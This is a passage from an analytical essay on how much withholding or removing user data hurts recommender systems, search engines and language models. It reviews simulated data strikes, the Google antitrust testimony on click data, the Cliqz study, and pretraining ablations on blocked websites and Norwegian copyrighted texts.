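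Vincent and colleagues also found that, on the smaller dataset, a strike by 37.5 percent of users lowered the score to that of a 1999 recommendation method with access to all the data. They take this to mean that collective action could cancel decades of progress in algorithms. On this test, though, those decades of progress had raised the score by about a point. The comparison is also between a system in which more than a third of users get no personalisation and an older one in which all users get it, so it doesn't show that recommendations for the remaining users fell to the 1999 level.

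### Strikes by people with something in common

On the smaller dataset, Vincent and colleagues also simulated strikes by half of a group, such as half of all women. They compared the effect on the other half of the group with the effect on users outside the group. They averaged each result over 50 random choices of which half strikes.

| Group, half of which strikes | Ratings by the group | Change in hits, rest of the group | Change in hits, other non-strikers | Ratio |
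|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 246,440 | −0.38% | −0.09% | 4.24 |
| Horror fans | 48,464 | −0.24% | −0.03% | 7.16 |
| Under-18s | 27,211 | −0.27% | −0.03% | 9.02 |
| Men | 753,769 | −0.71% | −0.64% | 1.11 |
| People aged 25 to 34 | 395,556 | −0.38% | −0.30% | 1.28 |
| Artists | 50,068 | +0.15% | −0.07% | −2.26 |

Users counted as horror fans if they had rated at least ten horror films and given them an average of four stars or more. When a simulated strike removed the data of half of these fans from training, recommendations worsened about seven times as much for the remaining fans as for other users. A simulated strike by men hurt everyone's recommendations about equally, because men make up most of the dataset.

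The largest ratios come from dividing by a number close to zero, and the losses are all below 1 percent. They look more serious next to the full benefit of personalisation, which is only about 1.8 percent of hits on this dataset. If under-18s gain as much from personalisation as everyone else, those who didn't strike lost around 15 percent of that gain, although the strikers had withdrawn only about 1.4 percent of all ratings. The result for artists is a reason for caution, however, because other artists' strike seems to have improved recommendations for those who didn't strike, which may just be noise in a small group.

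Vincent and colleagues tested whether a strike's effects are more concentrated when the group's tastes are unusual, as one would expect because other users' ratings can't replace theirs. They measured how much the films each group rated differed from those that users in general rated. The ordinary correlation between this difference and the ratio was 0.55, but the rank correlation, which gives extreme cases less influence, was 0.18 and not statistically significant. A few groups, such as under-18s and horror fans, may account for most of the apparent pattern.

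The choice of group also changed the total effect on non-strikers. In 34 of 50 groups, the damage was greater than expected from random strikers with the same number of ratings. A strike by "power users", the most active tenth, did 1.84 times the expected damage, while one by retired people did 0.52 times the expected damage.

Harming similar users can help or hinder organisers. A strike by women might put pressure on the company by driving other women to a competitor, but some women might refuse to join to avoid making the service worse for others who depend on it. The company could also run the same simulation with better data, and Vincent and colleagues worry that it would use the results to decide which groups it can ignore.

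### Giving the data to a competitor

In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) compared strikes with conscious data contribution, in which users give their data to a rival. They simulated a large company that starts with a full dataset and a small one that starts with almost no data. Participants gave their data to the small company, deleted it from the large one, or did both.

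They ran the experiment on the four datasets described earlier: film ratings, Pinterest interactions, small pictures and Wikipedia comments. Participation ranged from 1 to 50 percent, measured in users for the film ratings and Pinterest interactions and in data points for the pictures and comments. They retrained 70 models for each dataset, one for each combination of seven participation rates, five random draws and two companies.

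To compare the companies, Vincent and Hecht divided the small company's advantage over the floor by the large company's:

$$\text{data leverage power} = \frac{U_{\text{small}} - U_{\text{floor}}}{U_{\text{large}} - U_{\text{floor}}}$$

In their example, the floor is 50 percent accuracy, the large company scores 100 percent and the small one scores 70 percent. The small company is 20 points above the floor and the large one is 50 points above it, so the result is 20/50, or 0.4. If the participants also delete their data from the large company and its accuracy falls to 90 percent, the result rises to 20/40, or 0.5. When participants strike without contributing data, they used the relative loss defined earlier.

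For each share of the large company's advantage, the table gives the lowest tested participation rate at which the small company reached that share when nobody deleted any data.

| Task | 50% of the advantage | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest recommendations | 5% of users | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings (10 million) | 5% of users | 20% | 40% |
| Classifying pictures | 5% of data | 20% | 30% |
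| Detecting toxic comments | 5% of data | 20% | 40% |

Deleting the data as well made little difference. With 30 percent taking part, it increased data leverage power by at most 0.05. With 50 percent, it added 0.09 for the toxic comments and only 0.03 for Pinterest.

Contributing data has a much larger effect than deleting it because the first fifth of the data brings most of the improvement. A fifth therefore greatly helps a company that had no data, while a company that loses a fifth still has the other four-fifths. The table also suggests that a company that lost 80 percent of its film raters in a strike would keep about 80 percent of its advantage for those who remained. This agrees reasonably well with the 2019 result on 20 million ratings, although the two experiments used different quality scores.

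The qualification "for those who remained" also applies to the small company, because the figures in the table come from testing each company on its own users. On the fixed test set, the curves for the two recommenders became straight lines. On Pinterest, the small company with 20 percent of users placed the right item in its top five for 66 percent of its own users. For people it knew nothing about, it could only recommend popular items, which put the right item in the top five 17 percent of the time. If everyone tried the service, the average would be about 27 percent, just under a fifth of the way from 17 percent to the large company's score. A competitor that receives data from 20 percent of users therefore has a good product for those users and for anyone else who provides their history.

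Vincent and Hecht leave out everything else that affects whether people switch, such as prices and habit. For film ratings, the small company with 20 percent of users matched the best published accuracy of 2008. Some people would accept that accuracy from a company they wanted to support. If users have no competitor to switch to, a strike may be their only option.

### Fewer people or shorter histories

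These experiments used fairly simple models and old datasets, so larger and newer studies could have overturned their results. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (Abdou, 2026) at first seems to do so. Abdou trained recommenders on samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions, using 11 public datasets and ten combinations of software and algorithm. Abdou scored them with NDCG@10, which rewards a list of ten recommendations for including items the user chose, especially near the top. The largest sample gave the best score in about three-quarters of cases, and there was no visible point at which more data stopped helping.

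But Abdou made the samples smaller by removing about the same share of each person's records, so a 10% sample keeps most people but only about a tenth of each person's history. This simulates everybody sharing less, which makes the system worse at learning both individual users' tastes and general patterns among films or products. Abdou also drew each sample before running the training and scoring software, so the test data shrank along with the training data. The rising curves are therefore consistent with the finding that a large recommender can lose many users without much harm to the rest.

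*Optimal Dataset Size for Recommender Systems* (Arabzadeh, 2025) compared shortening every user's history with removing whole users, using seven datasets and averaging over 11 algorithms. Recommenders trained on half of every user's training history kept about 64 percent of their full-data NDCG@10 score. When enough users were removed to halve the training data, the recommenders reached about 110 percent of that full-data score, apparently doing better than with all users.

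The apparent improvement came largely from how the test was designed. Arabzadeh kept the total number of test interactions fixed, so with fewer users, a larger share of each user's history went into testing. A list of ten recommendations was then more likely to contain something the user had chosen. In a follow-up on two small datasets, using one algorithm that looks for users with similar tastes, Arabzadeh held each user's split between training and testing constant, and the number of users made little difference to the score. This supports the 2019 finding that a user's own history matters more than the number of users, though two datasets and one algorithm can't establish it for recommenders in general.

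Recommender systems need more history from some users than from others. In *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025), researchers removed parts of users' histories at prediction time while trying to keep 99 percent of the recommendation quality. Some users could give up far more than others with equally long histories, perhaps because their tastes were more predictable. These users could hide much of their history and still get nearly as good recommendations, but for the same reason, hiding it would put little pressure on the company.

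Companies still want more interaction data. *SORT* (2026), which presents a ranking model for industrial use, found that more data improved the model more than increasing its size or using longer user histories. However, "more data" included records from other parts of the service and extra passes over the same records. The comparison didn't remove any users, so it doesn't show what a company would lose if users went on strike.

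Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) tested whose data helps a recommender most in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*. They trained a recommender on a random fifth of users, trained it again with extra users of a particular type, and tested both versions on the original fifth. Adding very active users with unusual tastes improved the overall score most on all three datasets, which covered location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. On the check-in data, very active users with mainstream tastes supplied slightly more interactions but improved the score less, so volume alone doesn't explain the result. On the business reviews, extra users of any type hardly helped. The gains are probably larger than the losses would be if the same people left a full dataset, because the study added them to a small one.

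All of these experiments change the dataset in one step. *ERASE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in recommenders, notes that real deletion requests usually arrive in small batches and that companies already retrain their models every week or month. A company that honours the requests could therefore have a model without the strikers' data within weeks. But if a strike builds up slowly, new users and new ratings will replace some of the lost data, and the company may never face the sudden 30 percent loss in the simulations.

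## Search engines retrained with less click and query data

A search engine records what people type, which results they click, and whether they quickly return to try another. Outsiders rarely see what happens when a company removes this interaction data, but a lawsuit made one such test public. In *United States v. Google*, the US Department of Justice argued that Google's contracts to be the default search engine on phones and browsers kept rivals from collecting the queries and clicks they needed to compete. Google's lawyers asked Edward Fox, a computer scientist, to test how much the amount of interaction data affects search quality. The government then hired Douglas Oard, a search researcher at the University of Maryland, to review Fox's work.

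### Google with a twentieth of its data

For the 2022 test, Google took a snapshot of its search engine and retrained six of the components that rank web pages on about as much interaction data as Microsoft's Bing would have. Oard testified that this was around 5 percent of Google's own data (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings*, 2023). That fits the market shares in the court's later opinion, which found that Google handled nearly 90 percent of US searches in 2020 and Bing roughly 6 percent (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024).

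The quality score, IS4@5, runs from 0 to 100. Trained raters judge each of the first five items on a results page, and the formula gives the first item a weight of 1, the second 1/2, and so on down to 1/5 for the fifth. The main test used about 5,000 queries that Google drew at random from real searches.

*Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) reproduces Fox's two main figures. The retrained version scored 0.113 points (±0.117) lower than the snapshot, and Google scored 3.924 points (±0.328) higher than Bing. The first difference is 2.9 percent of the second, and Fox testified that interaction data does not explain the other 97 percent.

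Oard's slides don't give a confidence level for these intervals. If they are the usual 95 percent intervals, the loss from retraining is between roughly zero and 0.23 points, or up to 6 percent of the gap with Bing. If the figures after the plus-or-minus signs are standard errors, the loss could be as much as 0.34 points, or 9 percent of the gap. Either way, the loss can't be clearly distinguished from zero and explains less than a tenth of the gap.

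The test estimates what Google gains from having twenty times as much interaction data as Bing. It doesn't estimate how Google would do with none, because the retrained version still had a twentieth of Google's data, which is an enormous amount. The 3 percent is also not the share of Google's quality that comes from its users, since Fox divided the loss by Google's lead over a competitor rather than its lead over a minimum baseline.

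Google's engineers use Wikipedia as a yardstick for changes in IS because, like most people, they find a half-point change on a 100-point scale hard to interpret. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, testified that removing Wikipedia from the index (the stored pages that the engine can return) would lower IS by roughly half a point, which he called "a pretty significant difference". Oard had first seen the half-point figure for an older version of the score, IS3, whose scale matches the newer one only approximately. Oard told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the two versions score things in rather similar ways.

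Losing Wikipedia lowered Google's score by half a point. Retraining with less data lowered it by a little under a quarter of that amount, while Google's lead over Bing was nearly eight times that amount. The drop from losing Wikipedia is small partly because other pages move up to fill the empty places in the results. Google's test also removed more than Wikipedia, because it excluded every page that mentioned Wikipedia.

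### Components that kept all their data

Oard's first objection was that Google had retrained too little of the engine. The six components produce 11 of the signals that rank web pages, and another 11 signals kept all their data. Fox estimated that the six components accounted for 82 percent of the effect of interaction data on web ranking, while Oard thought the share might be anywhere from 70 to 85 percent. Scaling up the loss using Oard's range gives at most 0.16 points, or about 4 percent of the gap, so this part of the objection changes little by itself.

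However, scaling up assumes that the effects of the components add together. If several components learn the same things from clicks, those that kept their data can compensate for those that lost it, much as social media posts made up for the missing fiction in the grid. The loss from retraining all the components could then be considerably more than 0.16 points.

Google also uses interaction data for much besides web ranking. When someone mistypes a query and then corrects it, Google can learn the correction. It also uses clicks to decide which pages to keep in its index, and Oard recalled Google's estimate that the index would otherwise need to be about twice as large. A system called Glue combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes to decide whether to show features such as images and videos, and where on the page to put them. Fox said that retraining one of the six components might have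 had some effect on Glue, but never said that Google had retrained Glue itself.

This matters because IS4@5 scores the whole page, including features. Oard described a page with three features at the top and two web pages below. Under the weights above, the two web pages account for about 20 percent of the page's score, so if each got a point worse, the score would fall by only about 0.2 points. Google has a version of the score that covers only web pages, and using it would have avoided this dilution. The objection is a good one because features are common on results pages, but nobody has published how much features diluted the result on average.

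### A score that favours Google

The next objection was that measuring the gap with Bing in IS favors Google. All six retrained components learn partly from the same kind of ratings that Google uses to calculate IS, while Bing can't train on IS because it is proprietary. Oard compared this to American and British driving schools, whose students would each do better on their own country's test even if they were equally good drivers.

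Two other features of the comparison may have lowered Bing's ratings. About a third of the queries came from desktop computers, but the raters saw every result as it would look on a phone, where Bing's richer desktop features might not appear. In a separate 2020 Google test, raters who saw the two engines side by side found them comparable on desktop, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of eight Wikipedias. Google also had to collect Bing's results automatically, and in one 2020 comparison it had failed to tell Bing where the searcher was. Fox replied that Google had since fixed its problems collecting Bing's pages, but Oard believed this referred to a different problem.

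Oard couldn't calculate how much these errors had inflated the gap and doubted that correcting them would halve it. Fox's conclusion would mostly hold even if it did. Suppose the true loss is at the top of the 95 percent interval, the six components account for only 70 percent of the effect on web ranking, and the real gap is half the measured one. The loss would then be 0.33 points, about a sixth of the 1.96-point gap. Interaction data could explain most of Google's lead only if much of the data's value lay in things the test didn't measure.

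Training on ratings may also have made the loss itself smaller, though Oard didn't emphasize this. A component that learns from both clicks and raters can rely more on the raters when it has fewer clicks. This substitution is real, and a rival could pay for ratings too, but the test therefore didn't measure the value of clicks to a company that has nothing else to learn from.

### News, and twenty years of engineering

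A snapshot can't keep up with events. Oard gave the example of the query "nice pictures". People who type it usually want attractive images, but after the terrorist attack in Nice, France, many wanted news photographs from the city. Google detects such changes with Instant Glue, which uses the last 24 hours of interaction data and updates in about ten minutes. The snapshot scored noticeably worse than the live engine even before Google cut any data, although the public version of the slides blacks out the size of the difference.

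Fox knew about this limit and left out one heavily weighted signal because retraining it in a frozen system would have had no effect. The snapshot and the retrained version were both out of date, so comparing them couldn't show what a live engine would lose if it received only a twentieth of today's clicks. This is a serious omission for anyone planning a data strike, because strikers can withhold fresh data immediately, whatever the company does with their old data.

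Oard's broadest objection was that Google's engineers also learn from users. They look through queries that produce bad results, think of improvements, and test these on live users before releasing them. With fewer users, they would have had fewer ideas and noisier tests, and the ranking system in the snapshot might never have existed. Oard said that measuring this effect would mean replaying 20 years of development.

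Google's lawyers had a reasonable answer to this. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Oard agreed under cross-examination that Google had become more popular than AltaVista, then the dominant search engine, while Google had less data. He also accepted that Microsoft had reported large recent improvements to Bing that came from new AI models and not from more user data. The AltaVista case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Oard estimated that no search engine collected clicks until the mid-2000s. But both cases show that a company can make up for a lack of data with better methods.

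The objection holds against Fox's claim that none of the remaining 97 percent comes from interaction data, because a test that starts from a finished system can't support that claim. But the objection doesn't establish the opposite either. When the judge asked whether interaction data could explain the entire gap, Oard said it could but couldn't say how likely this was. Oard also couldn't repeat the experiment without access to Google's systems and the full data.

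### Rare queries

Fox concluded that interaction data was no more valuable for rare queries than for others. Oard's strongest objection came from Fox's own results on this point. Fox defined rare, or "long-tail", queries as the rarest quarter of searches. On a separate set of 15,000 queries, half of them rare, cutting the data lowered the score much more for the rare half than for the other half.

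Having less data should hurt results for rare queries more than for common ones. If Google receives a query twice a month, a company with a twentieth of Google's data would see it about once a year, which is too rarely to learn which result people prefer. For a query that millions of people type, a twentieth of the data is still enough.

The public slides hide the size of the loss on rare queries. Oard couldn't state it in open court, but he then discussed measuring a difference of about half a point, or one Wikipedia. If that was the loss on rare queries and other queries lost nothing, the average loss over all searches would be a quarter of that, or about 0.125 points. This is close to the 0.113 that Fox measured on the main set, so nearly all of the small average loss may have come from rare queries.

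### The court's rulings

Both sides accepted that interaction data brings diminishing returns, but they disagreed about whether Google had reached the point where more data is nearly worthless. Nayak testified that a company normally stops adding data at a "sweet spot", where its falling value no longer covers the rising cost of processing it. Some of Google's systems use 13 months of data, which Bing would need about two decades to collect. Oard took this as evidence that Google still benefits from data far beyond Bing's scale. It probably does, but the benefit may be small, since even a tiny improvement can be worth the cost of storage to a company of Google's size. Oard had no opinion on whether doubling Bing's data would substantially improve its results, and said that finding out would take another experiment.

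In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, restates the findings that Google's contracts had denied rivals the queries and data, or "scale", that they needed to compete effectively, and that scale was "the essential raw material" for building and improving a search engine. Google had wanted the court to draw a very different conclusion from Fox's 3 percent. But the finding that rivals need scale doesn't establish how many points of quality it would give them, and Mehta also credited Google's engineers and business decisions for its position.

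The September 2025 ruling ordered Google to share some of its search index and interaction data with qualified competitors under a six-year judgment. Mehta required Google to share less data than the government had asked for and excluded data on advertisements. The ruling describes knowledge derived from users' data as "a strong proxy for users' intent" and the data as "a critical input" for search engines, according to passages in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*.

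Google appealed. In a declaration covered by Search Engine Journal's *User Data Is Important In Google Search, Per Liz Reid’s DOJ Filing*, Reid, Google's head of search, describes how the company uses interaction data to train, build and operate its RankEmbed models. She also warns that a competitor with the data behind Glue and RankEmbed could train a language model on it. RankEmbedBERT was one of the six components in Fox's test, so Google has argued both that these components perform almost as well with a twentieth of the data and that the data is too valuable to hand over. The two positions are compatible, because in the simulations by Vincent and Hecht the same data was worth much more to a small company than to a large one that already had plenty.

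### A small search engine with fewer clicks

In *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2023) studied Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz agreed to produce results using different amounts of interaction data while keeping its algorithm fixed. Cliqz counted how often people who typed a given query had clicked on a given page, and also used the counts for similar queries. The researchers had Cliqz multiply every count by a fraction, from 90 percent down to 0.1 percent, and round down. A page with ten clicks would have five at the 50 percent level, one at 10 percent and none at 1 percent.

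They sorted one week of queries from German users into five groups by popularity and sampled 1,000 from each:

| Group | Share of distinct queries | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most popular) | 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| 3 | 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| 5 (rarest) | 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated the top five results for 493 of these queries on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated results from Google, Bing, and Cliqz with five different amounts of data, without knowing which engine had produced them. On average, Google did best, Bing came second and Cliqz was well behind. But the three engines were about equally good for the three most popular groups of queries, and Cliqz fell behind only in groups 4 and 5.

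Cutting the data produced the same split between popular and rare queries. For popular queries, Cliqz did about as well with 20 percent of its data as with all of it. For rare queries, the ratings were lower at every amount of data and were still rising when Cliqz used all of it. The overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's followed the same pattern.

Some of the clearest figures are for searches that returned nothing at all:

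| Data available to Cliqz | Empty results, about 300 rare queries | Empty results, about 200 more popular queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 1 |
| 50% | 27 | 1 |
| 20% | 36 | 6 |
| 10% | 54 | 10 |
| 1% | 195 | 55 |

Google and Bing had no empty results. Klein and colleagues gave each empty page the lowest rating, a reasonable choice because a user would be dissatisfied with it. When they excluded every query that had ever returned an empty page, the ratings fell less steeply as the data shrank, but their conclusions stayed the same.

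The rounding exaggerates the effect on rare queries. A page with a single click loses it at the first cut, to 90 percent of the data. If half of the users had actually left, about half of those single clicks would have survived. Rare queries depend on small counts, so some of the gain that Klein and colleagues found between 50 and 100 percent of the data probably comes from the rounding. Cliqz also didn't retrain or retune its algorithm for the smaller counts, which a company that had permanently lost the data would do.

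Klein and colleagues conclude that differences in search quality come largely from data and not from algorithms. Their experiment is better evidence that data matters than that algorithms matter little. Cliqz got worse at rare queries as it lost data, but the experiment couldn't show that Cliqz would have caught up with Google if it had gained more. Google might also have had a larger index or been better at working out what an unfamiliar query means.

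Even the good results on popular queries depended partly on Google's rankings. Cliqz collected its click counts through a browser and a browser extension, which recorded people's searches and clicks on any search engine they used, so many of the clicks must have been on results that Google had already ranked. A new company without access to clicks from other search engines might need much more than a fifth of Cliqz's data to do as well.

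### Where the two experiments agree

In both experiments, removing most of a search engine's interaction data did little harm to results for popular queries and more harm to results for rare ones. Their agreement is fairly good evidence because they had different funders, raters and scores, and because one involved retraining the ranking components while the other involved changing only the click counts.

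The Fox and Cliqz studies give very different impressions of how much rare queries matter overall, partly because they define rare queries differently. Fox's rare queries made up a quarter of searches by definition. In the Cliqz study, groups 4 and 5 made up 74 percent, but a fairly small number of German users had typed each of these queries about once in a week. Google would have received many of them often enough to learn which results people prefer. Even with a twentieth of its data, Google had about as much as Bing, whereas Cliqz was short of data for most searches before the experiment removed any.

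## Language models pretrained without some sources of text

Text is easier to replace than users' clicks on a search engine, which are available from few other sources. People copy, quote and summarise text, so a language model trained without a newspaper may still learn much of what the newspaper reported. Several teams have tested this by leaving whole groups of websites, books or newspapers out of pretraining.

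### Websites that block AI crawlers

Website owners can ask crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Since mid-2023, many large publishers have blocked AI companies' crawlers this way. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured what a model loses when its developer respects these requests.

They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, and removed the sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the tokens by 8 percent. The largest losses were mainly from news, science and health sites. For a third version, they also removed 1,158 news publishers to simulate the whole industry opting out, which cut the tokens by about another 4 percent.

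FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, so even the full collection lacks pages from sites that were blocking Common Crawl when it visited. The experiment therefore removes only sites that had once allowed Common Crawl to collect their pages.

Fan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on each version of the data. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, a small part of a collection of several trillion, so the models without the blocked sites were trained on more pages from other sites instead. Any loss in performance therefore reflects the value of the blocked sites relative to the pages that replaced them.

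The main quality score was an average over ten common benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the published scores:

| Training data | Average of ten benchmarks | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without blocked sites | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Without blocked sites or news publishers | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

(The ten published scores for the third model actually average 42.75, so there is a small error somewhere in that row.)

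Fan and colleagues conclude that respecting the opt-outs barely reduces a model's general knowledge. The scores are consistent with that, but they are noisier than the averages suggest. The model without the blocked sites beat the full model by 5.3 points on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to. It's hard to see why removing news and medical pages would help with that, so the difference is probably noise. It is also the only reason the model without the blocked sites comes out ahead overall, since the full model leads by 0.3 points on the other nine benchmarks.

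Each model was trained only once. If the average score on the ten tests varies by half a point between identical runs, these results are compatible with a loss of up to about 1.1 points. Guessing would score roughly 28 on these tests, and the full model scores only about 15 points higher. A loss of 1.1 points would be nearly 8 percent of that difference, and the blocked sites supplied about the same percentage of the tokens.

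Some of the tests also could not show much of a loss, because all three models scored close to chance on them. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so random guessing would get about 20% right, and the models scored between 20.2% and 20.8%. On OpenBookQA, where random guessing would get about 25% right, they scored between 25.4% and 27.4%.

Pinocchio, a test of factual claims, did show a gap. The model trained without the blocked sites did noticeably worse on facts that come from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that the blocked science and medical sites contain many tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers didn't test either separately.

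### Why removing the news changed so little

Pinocchio also has questions about facts that change over time and about political claims, for which news should matter most. The scores on these questions didn't fall even when Fan and colleagues removed all 1,158 news publishers from the training data. They attribute this to other websites republishing the news or reporting the same facts.

To check how much of the removed text was still there, they searched for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with pages from three of the blocked sites:

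| Blocked site | Share of documents with a match, all sites | Share after removing blocked sites |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

About three-quarters of the matches with the *New York Times* remained. One was a newspaper essay on conservation that an entertainment site had quoted, and another was an article about a quantum computing laboratory that someone had copied onto a personal website. Medical Xpress had often done the copying itself, republishing material from Stanford University and the Associated Press that other sites also carried. Blocking a crawler doesn't take a publisher's text out of the training data if the same text is on a site that allows crawling.

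The search finds only word-for-word copies and misses articles that retell a story in new words, so it probably understates how much of the information remained.

Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with the help of a language model, about details in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on all sites got 28.9 percent right, the one trained without blocked sites got 27.5 percent, and the one trained without any of the news publishers got 27.3 percent. Random guessing would get 25 percent right. The 1.4-point drop from removing blocked sites is therefore more than a third of the full model's advantage over guessing, but it amounts to only 14 questions, too few to rule out chance.

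A model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens without the blocked sites scored 30.2 percent, higher than the model trained on 100 billion tokens that included them. In this case, seventeen times as much text more than made up for the missing sites. Developers will probably make this argument when they negotiate with newspapers.

However, this argument is limited because other sites can republish only what someone first reports. Every model in this experiment learned from copies of existing journalism. If newspapers closed or put all new reporting where nobody could copy it, there would be no copies of new newspaper articles to train on.

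### Adding the blocked sites back late in training

Training a separate model from scratch for every removed set takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues also tried a design that needs less. They trained one model without the blocked sites, then continued training separate copies of it on different data. One copy trained only on permitted sites. The others added back blocked news sites, medical sites, or mathematics and science sites. During this last stage, they made the adjustments to the model gradually smaller, as developers usually do at the end of pretraining.

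The continuations share most of their training, which saves computation and removes some of the random variation. But this design measures what a source adds to a model that has already learned a great deal from other text, which differs slightly from the effect of leaving the source out of pretraining altogether. The order of training may also matter, since a model may retain more of the text it is trained on last.

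Fan and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The short version added 10 billion tokens to a model that had trained on 90 billion, and the long version added 100 billion to one that had trained on 1.6 trillion. They found a consistent effect only for the medical sites:

| Last stage of training | PubMedQA | Pinocchio's health and science claims |
|---|---|---|
| Short run, permitted sites only | 57.4 | 41.5 |
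| Short run, with blocked medical sites | 57.0 | 42.1 |
| Long run, permitted sites only | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| Long run, with blocked medical sites | 63.0 | 46.9 |

PubMedQA tests models on questions about biomedical research papers. Its scores here are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that the test has 500 questions, so the 1.6-point gain in the long training run would be eight more correct answers. In the short training run, the number of correct answers fell by two. The 2.4-point gain on health and science claims is more persuasive, although adding the mathematics and science sites also raised that score by 1.1 points.

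The small amount of added text is another reason for caution. Fan and colleagues added around 10 billion tokens from the blocked medical sites, in their natural proportion, to a collection of 4.5 trillion. The medical text would therefore be about 0.2 percent of the last stage, which is a small share to change a score by two points.

The medical loss is still plausible. The nine largest blocked medical sites, including WebMD, Healthline and BioMed Central, had about ten times as many tokens in the collection as the ten largest blocked news sites. A detailed account of a rare disease is also less likely than a news story to appear on dozens of other sites. Measuring the loss, however, would require several more runs and a longer test.

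### Norway's books and newspapers

Norway is a useful case because text in a small language has fewer substitutes than English-language news does. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rights holders asked the government for compensation if AI developers trained on their works. The Ministry of Culture and Equality told the National Library to find out how much those works contribute to language models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

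Researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on two collections of text. The smaller had 40 billion words from web pages, government documents, computer code, and books and newspapers that were out of copyright or available under suitable agreements. The larger added 18 billion words from books and 9 billion from newspapers whose copyright publishers control. Norway's National Library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the newspapers published in the country, so the text excluded from the smaller collection was close to all of the country's published work.

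Across nine skills, such as translation, summarising and world knowledge, the model trained on the smaller collection averaged 46.0 points and the model trained on the larger one averaged 49.1, which is 6.7 percent higher.

To keep the balance between languages, de la Rosa and colleagues also added more foreign-language web text, Wikipedia articles and code to the larger collection. This came to about 15 billion words, over a third of everything they added. Both models trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the first model made roughly three passes over the smaller collection and the second made roughly two over the larger one. The 3.1-point difference therefore combines the value of the copyrighted works, the value of the other text, and the benefit of less repetition.

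To separate types of text, de la Rosa and colleagues took the model trained on the smaller collection and trained it further on one part of the copyrighted material at a time. These percentages are calculated from their total scores:

| Text added | Words (billions) | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | +5.2% |
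| Books written in Norwegian | 13.4 | +3.4% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.2% |
| All books | 18.1 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.4% |

This isn't a clean comparison either. The starting model didn't get the same amount of further training on its own data, so some of each gain could come from training for longer. The amount of repetition also differed, since the model given fiction trained on it about four times, while the one given nonfiction and newspapers trained on them about once.

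The total score also doesn't show which skills improved. Newspapers raised the score for Norwegian language, which includes things like grammar and comma placement, from 38 to 58, and the score for translation from 42 to 53. On the other seven skills taken together, the newspaper model did slightly worse than the model it started from. It's not surprising that carefully edited articles improve a model's comma placement, but a ministry that read only the total might conclude that newspapers improve every skill.

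The poor result for fiction depends even more on the choice of tests. The model trained further on fiction wrote more varied prose than any of the others, but none of the tests involved writing a story. de la Rosa and colleagues say that Norwegian needs new tests of creative writing and understanding plots. If the government paid authors according to this total score, novelists would get nothing, mainly because of which tests were included.

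The most important result for a negotiation is that the gain from the larger collection fell from 6.7 percent to 0.6 percent when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. Both models built on Mistral 7B easily beat the best one trained from scratch.

de la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral 7B may have learned so much already that more text of any kind added little, or its training data may already have included similar copyrighted works. They can't tell which is right because Mistral hasn't disclosed what it trained the model on. If the first explanation is right, Norwegian publishers have little to withhold from a developer with a good English model. If the second is right, the works are valuable and the comparison never removed them.

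Teaching the models to follow instructions also reduced the difference. After training on nearly 5,000 written instructions, the model trained from scratch on the larger collection led by 2.9 percent. Post-training can evidently make up for some of what a model missed in pretraining, at least on these tests.

The study ended with an actual withdrawal of data, after some rights holders saw the results and demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that had let the researchers distribute models trained on their text. The rights holders could stop the release of a model, so the researchers removed about a billion words of newspapers, or 2.5 percent of the smaller collection, and trained new models. These performed about as well as the earlier ones.

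### Meta's experiments with pirated books

Large developers run many ablations but rarely publish them. One set became public in an internal document filed in a copyright suit that authors brought against Meta. Newscontroller's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), a repost of a Business Insider article, describes the results. Meta's researchers replaced part of Llama's training data with books from Library Genesis, trained the model again, and compared the scores.

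Adding science, technology and fiction books improved the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 4.5 percent, while adding only fiction improved it by 6 percent. On SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, scores improved by up to 5.5 percent.

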